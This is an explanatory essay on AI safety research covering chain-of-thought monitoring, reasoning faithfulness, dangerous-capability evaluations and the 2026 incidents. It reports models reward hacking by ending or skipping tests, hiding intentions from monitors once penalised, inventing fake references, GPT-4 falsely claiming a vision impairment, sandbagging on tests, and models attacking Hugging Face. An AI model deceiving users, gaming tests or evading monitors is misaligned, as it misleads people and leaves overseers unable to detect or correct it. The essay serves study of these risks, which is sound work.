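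If a model has 100 layers and each layer can complete one step, the model can solve a problem with 80 dependent steps in a single pass, without writing anything first. A problem with 1,000 such steps needs at least ten passes, and the model has to write something after each of the first nine. Real layers do not correspond to such neat steps, but the number of steps that fit into one pass is still limited.

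By this argument, the text must carry some of the information, but people may not be able to understand it, because a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned language from human writing and tend to use it as people do. They also expect that a model would need long planning to cause the most severe harms, such as copying itself out of its developer's computers unnoticed, though they call this an open question.

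Models often also write out their reasoning on easier problems that they could solve without it. Monitoring on these problems depends on a tendency that further training might change.

### Faithfulness before o1

Wei and colleagues had already listed "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" among the advantages of written reasoning, because a reader could see how the model might have reached its answer and where it went wrong. They added that nobody could yet fully describe the computations behind an answer.

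Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its answer. In July 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested the faithfulness of a 175-billion-parameter chatbot's reasoning by tampering with it, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment they cut the reasoning off early and asked for an answer. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

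In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%, the correct option. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model worked out 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so it had clearly used its written reasoning.

To summarise the cut-off experiment, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the reasoning it had left. The area above this curve is 0 if cutting the reasoning never changes the answer, and it grows as the model depends more on the text. They measured the effect of mistakes in the same way. Four of the eight tests show the range:

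| Test | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Dependence (text cut off) | Dependence (mistake added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra test, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three science tests. The model depended most on its reasoning on the two tests where it scored lowest without reasoning, as one would expect if models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. But difficulty depends on the model, and on most of the tests larger models gave less faithful reasoning than smaller ones, perhaps because they could more often solve the problems without it.

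Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the reasoning carried hidden information. It did not seem to, because paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), published the same month, had models split a question into smaller ones. Their answers then changed much more often when the researchers corrupted the reasoning, which suggests that developers can influence faithfulness.

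Before o1, researchers had tests for whether a chain of thought was faithful and some idea of when it wasn't. But the reasoning in Lanham and colleagues' experiments averaged four sentences, and nobody had trained the model to reason at length, so o1's reasoning could have turned out to be more or less faithful.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

The system card for o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) describes an early attempt at monitoring. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check 102,443 of the model's chains of thought and answers, all produced in response to artificial prompts, for cases in which the model knowingly misled the user. GPT-4o flagged 811, or 0.79%. In 389 of these, the answer was false and the reasoning contained some sign that the model had registered this. In one case, a user asked for more references about brownies. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not look up web addresses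 and should write plausible ones, and its answer listed recipes and links that did not exist.

The monitor had been right 92% of the time on a small set of examples. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of the honest answers in the larger test, it would have raised about 8,000 flags, more than it did. But the test results don't show how many misleading answers the monitor missed. OpenAI warned that the reasoning might already be less than fully legible and faithful. Publishing the test on release day was easier than it looks, since even outside testers had been using versions of the model since early August.

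The release announcement also mentioned instances of reward hacking, which researchers had already seen in the Atari experiments. Six months later, in March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) described reward hacking in much more detail. OpenAI was training a model more capable than o1 to work on software, and rewarded it if the software passed a set of tests. The model found ways to end the program before all the tests had run and to make it skip tests. Both tricks spread to nearly every training task.

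The researchers could find these two tricks with a simple text search, so they could check the monitors' answers. They gave two GPT-4o monitors the same instructions. One read only the monitored model's actions and final output, and the other also read its reasoning.

| | Actions and output only | With the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
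| Both tricks combined | 60% | 95% |
| Share of flags confirmed by the text search | 81% | 77% |

Out of 100 hacks, the monitor missed about 40 without access to the model's reasoning and about 5 with it. The slightly lower share of confirmed flags is hard to interpret, because the monitor was meant to flag any kind of cheating and the text search could confirm only two kinds. The monitor, GPT-4o, was a much weaker programmer than the model it monitored, so a developer might be able to supervise a strong model with a weaker one that it trusts more.

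Both tricks were easy to recognise once somebody knew about them, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch subtler ones. The researchers noticed the early exits as soon as the monitor did. The monitor also caught rarer forms of cheating. The researchers had found few that it missed, but they had not yet searched systematically.

When Baker and colleagues rewarded another model for reasoning that the monitor did not flag, the model improved at first, but with further training it kept cheating and hid its intentions. They therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if this makes the model less capable or more expensive to run. They call this trade-off a "monitorability tax".

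### Testing with hints

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can predict or detect what the model does. It is less demanding than faithfulness, because a chain of thought that leaves out much of the computation may still include what a monitor needs. To measure either, researchers have to know what the model did or what influenced it without relying on the chain of thought. Giving the model a hint is a simple way to do this.

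Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly with B. The researchers ask again and add that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now chooses C, the hint changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the text mentions the professor. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, write the condition in roughly this form:

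relied on the hint = 1 if answer with hint = hinted answer, and answer with hint ≠ answer without hint; otherwise 0

If the model answers C both times, the result is 0, because it would have chosen C anyway.

Anthropic researchers applied a hint test to reasoning models in a May 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had influenced them, and mentioned some types of hint only 25% of the time.

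In March 2026, Young compared what models wrote in their reasoning with what they told the user. He gave 498 questions to 12 models with public weights, along with six types of misleading hint, including a professor's opinion, an earlier answer and supposedly leaked information. Of roughly 35,000 responses, 10,506 gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

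| Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Both 55.4% and 11.8% are shares of all 10,506 cases. The hint appeared in the reasoning in 9,222 cases (87.8%), but in 5,820 of those (63.1%) it was missing from the answer. A monitor that read only the answers would miss 7,056 cases, about two thirds of the total. A monitor that also read the reasoning would miss 1,236.

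The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not its answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models were relatively open about following the professor, whom they mentioned in both their reasoning and their answer in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was the model's own earlier answer, they mentioned it only in their reasoning in 72.2% of cases.

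These figures probably overstate how much the models disclosed in their reasoning. The search terms include common words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which could easily turn up by accident in thousands of words of reasoning. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it decided the answer. Young counted every wrong answer that matched the hint without checking how the model answered the same question with no hint, so some models may have made the same mistake on their own. In other work, he found that changing only the detection method can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. The Anthropic result and Young's 87.8% are therefore not directly comparable.

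An answer that leaves out the hint is not necessarily an attempt to deceive, since answers are much shorter than the reasoning behind them. Young suggests that the omissions are a by-product of training that rewards only the answer. For monitoring, the cause matters less than the need to read the reasoning as well as the answer.

### The July 2025 position paper

Korbak and colleagues published their paper on 15 July 2025, ten months after the release of o1-preview. Its 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper contains no new experiments. Korbak and colleagues argue that monitoring chains of thought is a useful safety method that developers did not plan for and could lose through ordinary product decisions.

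They described several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor chains of thought. Heavier reinforcement learning could make reasoning drift away from readable English, since the reward depends on the result and not on whether a person can follow the text. DeepSeek had already seen something like this in R1-Zero, a version of its model trained by reinforcement learning without initial worked examples. According to Young, R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. Developers might also train the reasoning to be shorter or to look inoffensive. Even training only the answers could change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Finally, a new design could let a model reason at length without writing its reasoning down.

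The paper asked developers to agree on tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It also asked companies to document any decision to use a design that made reasoning harder to monitor. It argued against an absolute rule because some forms of training on the reasoning might make a model much safer, which could justify a small loss of monitorability. It made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users, which would let more people report problems but put companies under pressure to make the text look safe.

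### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, almost 14 months after the position paper. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra misbehaves, its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The system card calls the decline "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes. The card reports the decline at most output lengths, so Astra writing less does not seem to explain it.

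*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay that quotes the card at length, explains that OpenAI tested Astra both under normal conditions and while encouraging it to evade monitoring. When encouraged, Astra could sometimes avoid detection. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, which it took as a sign that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

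This differed from the findings of six months earlier. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI had tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models could not reliably follow even simple instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. Astra has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the March result is no longer a safe guide to OpenAI's newest model.

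OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A loss of monitorability could produce the same result. If a model cheats 100 times and the monitor's success rate falls from 95% to 48%, the number of flags drops from 95 to 48 even though the model behaves the same. Astra also did better on separate alignment tests, so some of the improvement may well be real. But a revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), made six days after release, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should keep the limits of monitoring in mind.

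OpenAI followed two of the position paper's recommendations by testing for the decline and publishing what it found. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, as Gizmodo points out in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI still released the model, with a monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools.

### Reasoning that is not written as text

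Astra also partly uses the kind of design the position paper had warned about. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, explains that OpenAI used recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in part of the model. A group of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before passing it on. Suppose the 100-layer model in the earlier example runs 20 of its layers 50 times each. A single pass then has room for 80 + 20 × 50 = 1,080 steps, so the 1,000-step problem no longer requires written reasoning.

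Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to looped designs. OpenAI has therefore not attributed Astra's decline to its architecture, and the timing alone doesn't show that the architecture caused it.

Several critics were less worried about Astra than about what would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the position paper, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Companies have good commercial reasons to use looping. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy.

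In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested how much worse monitoring would be if people could not read a model's reasoning. They compared small models that reason in text with models that reason in strings of numbers, all with about 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to use a hint that gave the correct answer whenever it was present. A monitor then had to work out from a single response whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

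Written reasoning helped with mathematics. If a model calculates that a job takes 55 days but answers 60, as the hint suggested, the mismatch reveals that it followed the hint. Written reasoning helped less with general questions, where many explanations can support the same answer. The most consistent method was to probe the model's internal activity while it produced the answer, which worked about as well whether or not the reasoning was in text. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is readable.

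This makes unreadable reasoning look less disastrous, but only for a narrow kind of monitoring. The researchers trained the probe on examples where they already knew whether the model had used the hint. A developer looking for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour has no such examples, but anyone can notice an unexpected plan without them if it is written in plain English. Outside researchers usually cannot see a commercial model's internal activity. The study also tested models with 1 billion parameters on short questions, which is very different from monitoring a frontier model that works for hours.

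### Training for monitorability

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) argued that developers could deliberately restore monitorability. The paper's method rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. Because the reward is not a monitor's verdict, the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought, each with its own output. The method then checks how likely each output is after its own reasoning compared with its average likelihood after all of the group's reasoning:

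reward = (1 / length of output) × [log p(output | prompt, own reasoning) − log(average of p(output | prompt, reasoning) over the group)]

Suppose the output is a single word and there are four chains of thought. The word has a probability of 0.80 after the chain that produced it, and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.80 / 0.25) = 1.16. If the reasoning were so vague that the word had a probability of 0.25 after all four chains, the reward would be log 1 = 0. The model therefore gets a higher reward when its reasoning is specific about what it will do.

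A model could cheat by developing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model when the same reasoning leads to different outputs than it did before training. They also focus on the least informative chains of thought, so that the model can't raise its average just by improving those that were already clear.

They first tried this on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, after training it to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. Shortening the reasoning had lowered the score on a difficult science test from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broad knowledge test but only 24% on a mathematics exam.

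A second experiment applied the method to a smaller model that earlier training had taught to cheat at programming without revealing it. The monitor's success rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and its false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Cheating fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%. A third experiment used a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects. The new training reduced these denials from 55.6% of relevant cases to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

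The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is generous. The method recovered less than that on the knowledge test and the mathematics exam, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating in the programming experiment. These are nevertheless large improvements for a method that uses no information about which behaviour the monitor is looking for. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they used controlled test models and do not know whether the gains would extend to naturally occurring failures in stronger agents or survive further training. Nobody has shown that the method would reverse the decline in Astra.

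### How far to rely on it

The practical case for monitoring chains of thought is strong. Monitoring them caught far more reward hacking than monitoring actions alone, and a relatively weak model could do the monitoring. It can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

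The case against relying on chain-of-thought monitoring is mostly that an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the model may not have needed to write the important part down. A flagged plan to cheat is still good evidence of a problem, whatever else the reasoning leaves out. As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing out the important steps, so the same monitor may gradually detect less. Korbak and colleagues also point out that some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

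A developer could reasonably use these monitors to find misbehaviour, but should not treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety. It also needs to remeasure monitorability for each new model, since Astra shows that results from the previous model may not hold. OpenAI now says it needs ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

### The lags

Every interval starts or ends on 12 September 2024. The position paper is not in the table because it proposed research instead of reporting any.

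| Measure | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Wei and colleagues describe reasoning as a window on the model | Just over 2½ years |
| Lead | Lanham and colleagues' faithfulness tests | About 14 months |
| Discovery lag | OpenAI reports knowingly false answers and reward hacking | None |
| Study lag, knowingly false answers | OpenAI's test on 102,443 chains of thought | None, if a preliminary study counts |
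| Study lag, reward hacking | Baker and colleagues | 6 months |
| Study lag, undisclosed hints | Anthropic's hint test | At most 8 months |
| Mitigation lag, misbehaviour during tool use | OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use by customers | At most 24 months |
| Mitigation lag, reasoning that omits what influenced the answer | None known on a deployed system | Still open |

The early studies came quickly partly because researchers already had suitable methods. They had been altering prompted reasoning and planting misleading cues since 2023, and could do much the same with reasoning models. Access to the models' reasoning also mattered. OpenAI could read o1's full reasoning before the public had the model, and Baker and colleagues ran their monitor on a later model during its training. Outsiders saw only summaries of o1's reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning they could examine,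 came out four months after o1-preview.

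## Tests for dangerous capabilities written before models could pass them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network without help. Researchers wrote many of these tests while every model still failed them, so safety work had a lead here. Companies cited the failures as a reason to release their models. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* summarises the argument that if an AI can't do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. Companies could rely on this argument from 2023 until about mid-2025 for biological weapons, and until early 2026 for hacking.

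### How a test works

Testers start with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what they would need to do. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide by practitioners, connects this step to the design of the test. Suppose testers worry that an unskilled criminal will try to steal a company's files. He can buy a stolen password but doesn't know how to get from the first computer to the one that holds the files. The testers could build a small imitation network, give the model a password and some tools, and see how far it gets. They also need a comparison, such as how long an expert takes or how far the criminal would get with a search engine.

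A model's failure is reassuring only if the task is easier than the real crime and the testers got the model's best performance. They may have to switch off its refusals, let it reason at length, give it many attempts or train it on similar tasks. A pass is harder to interpret, because the simulated network may lack the defenses and alarms of a real one. An easy test therefore becomes much less useful once models pass it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that developers also use such tests to predict what later models will be able to do, which they can only infer from existing ones, and argues that developers should state and justify their assumptions.

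Testers may miss part of a model's ability, and the next model will have more. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore recommends a safety buffer, with the alarm set below the dangerous level, sometimes far enough below to give months of warning. If ability grows at a steady rate, the warning time is

warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / alarm level)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and testers set the alarm at 4 hours. The gap is two doublings, which take 14 months if ability doubles every seven months and 8 months if it doubles every four. If the testers bring out only half of the model's ability, it can already do 8-hour tasks when the alarm goes off, which leaves 4 months at the faster rate.

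### GPT-4 and the first frameworks

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on its own. The testers set up early versions of GPT-4 to run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of themselves. The tasks included tricking a particular person with a fraudulent message and installing a language model on a new server. In one trial, GPT-4 messaged a worker on a hiring website to get help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment.

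OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at surviving on its own. The evidence was weaker than it could have been because the testers could not train the model further and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts. The testing team later became METR, a separate non-profit.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests for them and says what protections it will add when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, is for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons, including biological weapons. OpenAI's similar "High" threshold for biology covers models that could meaningfully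 help novices create known biological threats.

The companies based these plans on tests that some of them already considered unreliable. A few weeks after publishing its policy, Anthropic warned in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) that many existing tests were limited indicators of capability or safety.

### Biology

LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, came out in July 2024. Two months later, o1-preview scored 75% on the part about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Models had passed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a web search won't answer, less than a year after its release in 2023. According to Transformer, OpenAI used both tests to assess biological risk and Anthropic used GPQA. By February 2026, Anthropic was listing another part of LAB-Bench,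 on scientific figures, among its ordinary benchmarks for image understanding.

Because o1-preview scored close to the experts, OpenAI could no longer cite a low score as evidence that the model couldn't help anyone make a weapon, though the new score didn't show that it could. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", and in biology they failed within months.

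OpenAI tested its reasoning model o3 that spring with four sets of questions on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* notes that OpenAI described the first as "reaching saturation", and that o3 matched or beat human experts on the rest. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices but not yet able to, and did not explain what result would have changed this conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same complaint about Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose reports also usually did not explain why strong results should indicate safety.

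When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, so it applied them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser, as having "High" capability in biology. Both companies described these decisions as precautions.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an AI evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Most of the biology tests measured what a model knows, but sceptics think the hard part of making a weapon is the physical work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the tests measure too little to be strong evidence that amateurs could make a weapon with a model's help. It still considers Anthropic's precautions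 largely justified, because the results make the danger plausible. To answer the sceptics, researchers would probably need to watch people do the physical work.

#### A trial with novices

In a trial from June to August 2025, researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Some could use the language models of the time, while others had only the internet. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

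If the groups were about equal in size, those rates amount to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Its result is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but a moderate one is still possible. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers reported a modest benefit.

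The researchers published the trial in February 2026, about half a year after it ended. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had released more capable models, so the result no longer showed how much help a novice could get from current models. Some of that delay is hard to avoid, since a trial like this needs a laboratory, supervisors and weeks of participants' time. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026.

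### Hacking

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September 2026, less than seven months later, it gave GPT-6 Astra the top rating, "Critical". That rating is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the same rise with a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

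The difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. Going from half the steps to a complete attack is stronger evidence of progress. But AISI's network had no defenders looking for intruders, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

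Other tests soon had the same problem as LAB-Bench. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's November 2026 system card, describes one hacking benchmark as "essentially saturated". Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client wanted a test in which models exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

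#### METR's ceiling

METR avoids a single pass mark by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It gives each task a length based on how long a skilled person needs, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model completes 8-hour tasks half the time and 1-hour tasks 89% of the time.

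To find h reliably, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In May 2026 it put Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours" and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Under the formula with β at 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon would pass about seven out of ten 8-hour tasks, and a model with a 40-hour horizon would pass about eight. Doubling the horizon would therefore add only one pass, which could easily be chance. METR can fix this by writing longer tasks, but it must then measure how long people take to do them.

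### How long the lead was

The table counts from each company's first framework to the date it first treated a model as having reached the threshold.

| Threshold | First framework | Threshold reached | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 months |
| OpenAI's "High" for biology | December 2023 | July 2025 | 19 months |
| OpenAI's "High" for cybersecurity | December 2023 | February 2026 | Almost 26 months |
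| OpenAI's "Critical" for cybersecurity | December 2023 | September 2026 | About 32½ months |

These leads apply to the general idea of each threshold. Counting from April 2025, when OpenAI rewrote its definitions, reduces the lead for biology to three months. Individual tests could also have much shorter leads than the frameworks, such as LAB-Bench's two months.

Companies also have room to decide when a model has reached a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents from November 2026 that concern Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic reported that the model had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and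 what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the threshold applies to progress the company observes or expects.

Mowshowitz argues that the released model should have counted too. He cites an estimate that it had sped up progress 1.88-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, which includes 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent updates to this threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Part of the lead therefore depends on which version of the threshold we count.

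Mowshowitz has a similar objection to the biology results for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that expert teams using the model would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but wants Anthropic to say in advance what result would count as reaching it.

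### The time given to testers

GPT-4's developers had about seven months between the end of training and release. By July 2026, some outside testers told Axios, they were getting days instead of weeks to test a model before release. Several groups often shared a single connection to the model with a usage limit, so they could not run large tests in that time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed much of this on the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

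Governments can sometimes get testers more time. The US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that evaluators could test its capabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI first limited the model to trusted partners and released it to the public on 9 July 2026, about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks testing just before release is too late, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test that July. In September, OpenAI said it would let outsiders assess models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

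On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR would examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire would analyse models during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

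### Testing what models choose to do

Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer has to argue that the model won't do it, or that safeguards will stop it. Chan told Transformer in early 2025 that the industry was "not at all" ready for this change. The older tests are of limited help because they measure the most a model can do, and a developer now also needs to know how the model behaves with ordinary users and with people trying to misuse it.

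In November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* described problems with these tests of behaviour. Many tests count refusals, so a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well while failing people who need support. Many also use a single question, although people often get harmful information by escalating gradually. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends having a second AI system play the user over a whole conversation and failing the model if any of its answers is inappropriate. Small choices can also change the results, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options.

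Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that this could happen more often than its researchers can detect, and that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. A low score would then be weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep rebuilding their tests.

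### Whether early tests brought earlier safeguards

Anthropic named the danger of models helping people make biological weapons 20 months before it released Claude Opus 4, and published its method for blocking weapons-related requests four months before the release. This preparation probably let it apply the new protections on the day it released the first model that seemed to need them. Nobody had shown by then that a model helped novices in a laboratory. A later trial found only a modest benefit, with no significant difference in completing the core sequence of tasks. A company that waited for such a trial would have added its safeguards at least nine months later.

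The companies might have protected biology first even without the tests, because they already feared biological weapons more than most other misuse. On one model, AISI's testers took far longer to get past the biology safeguards than the others, which fits the idea that thresholds lead to stronger safeguards. But the difference could also be because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate uses in biology than in other areas.

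Cybersecurity is the better case for judging whether early tests lead to strong defences, because it had a threshold and plenty of legitimate uses. Developers had more time to prepare than in biology, but AISI's testers still got past GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, so the tests may still have affected who got the models.

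OpenAI responded differently to a similar result. GPT-5.5 could also complete AISI's 32-step attack and seemed only slightly worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but OpenAI released a version to the public and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse, as Transformer reported.

Anthropic has since tied its decisions less closely to its own tests. In February 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the new version drops the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risks are under control. In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei cited the company's strict biology filters and its delay of Mythos as safety measures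 taken at substantial cost.

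## Autonomous agents and the incidents of 2026

Early chatbots answered a question and waited for the next one. By 2026, agents could work on a task for hours or days without a person checking each step. The change was gradual, as the length of task that models could complete grew from one model to the next. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour limit of what METR could reliably measure. Longer runs leave more time for something to go wrong. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule in each hour, it would break at least one in about 38% of 48-hour runs.

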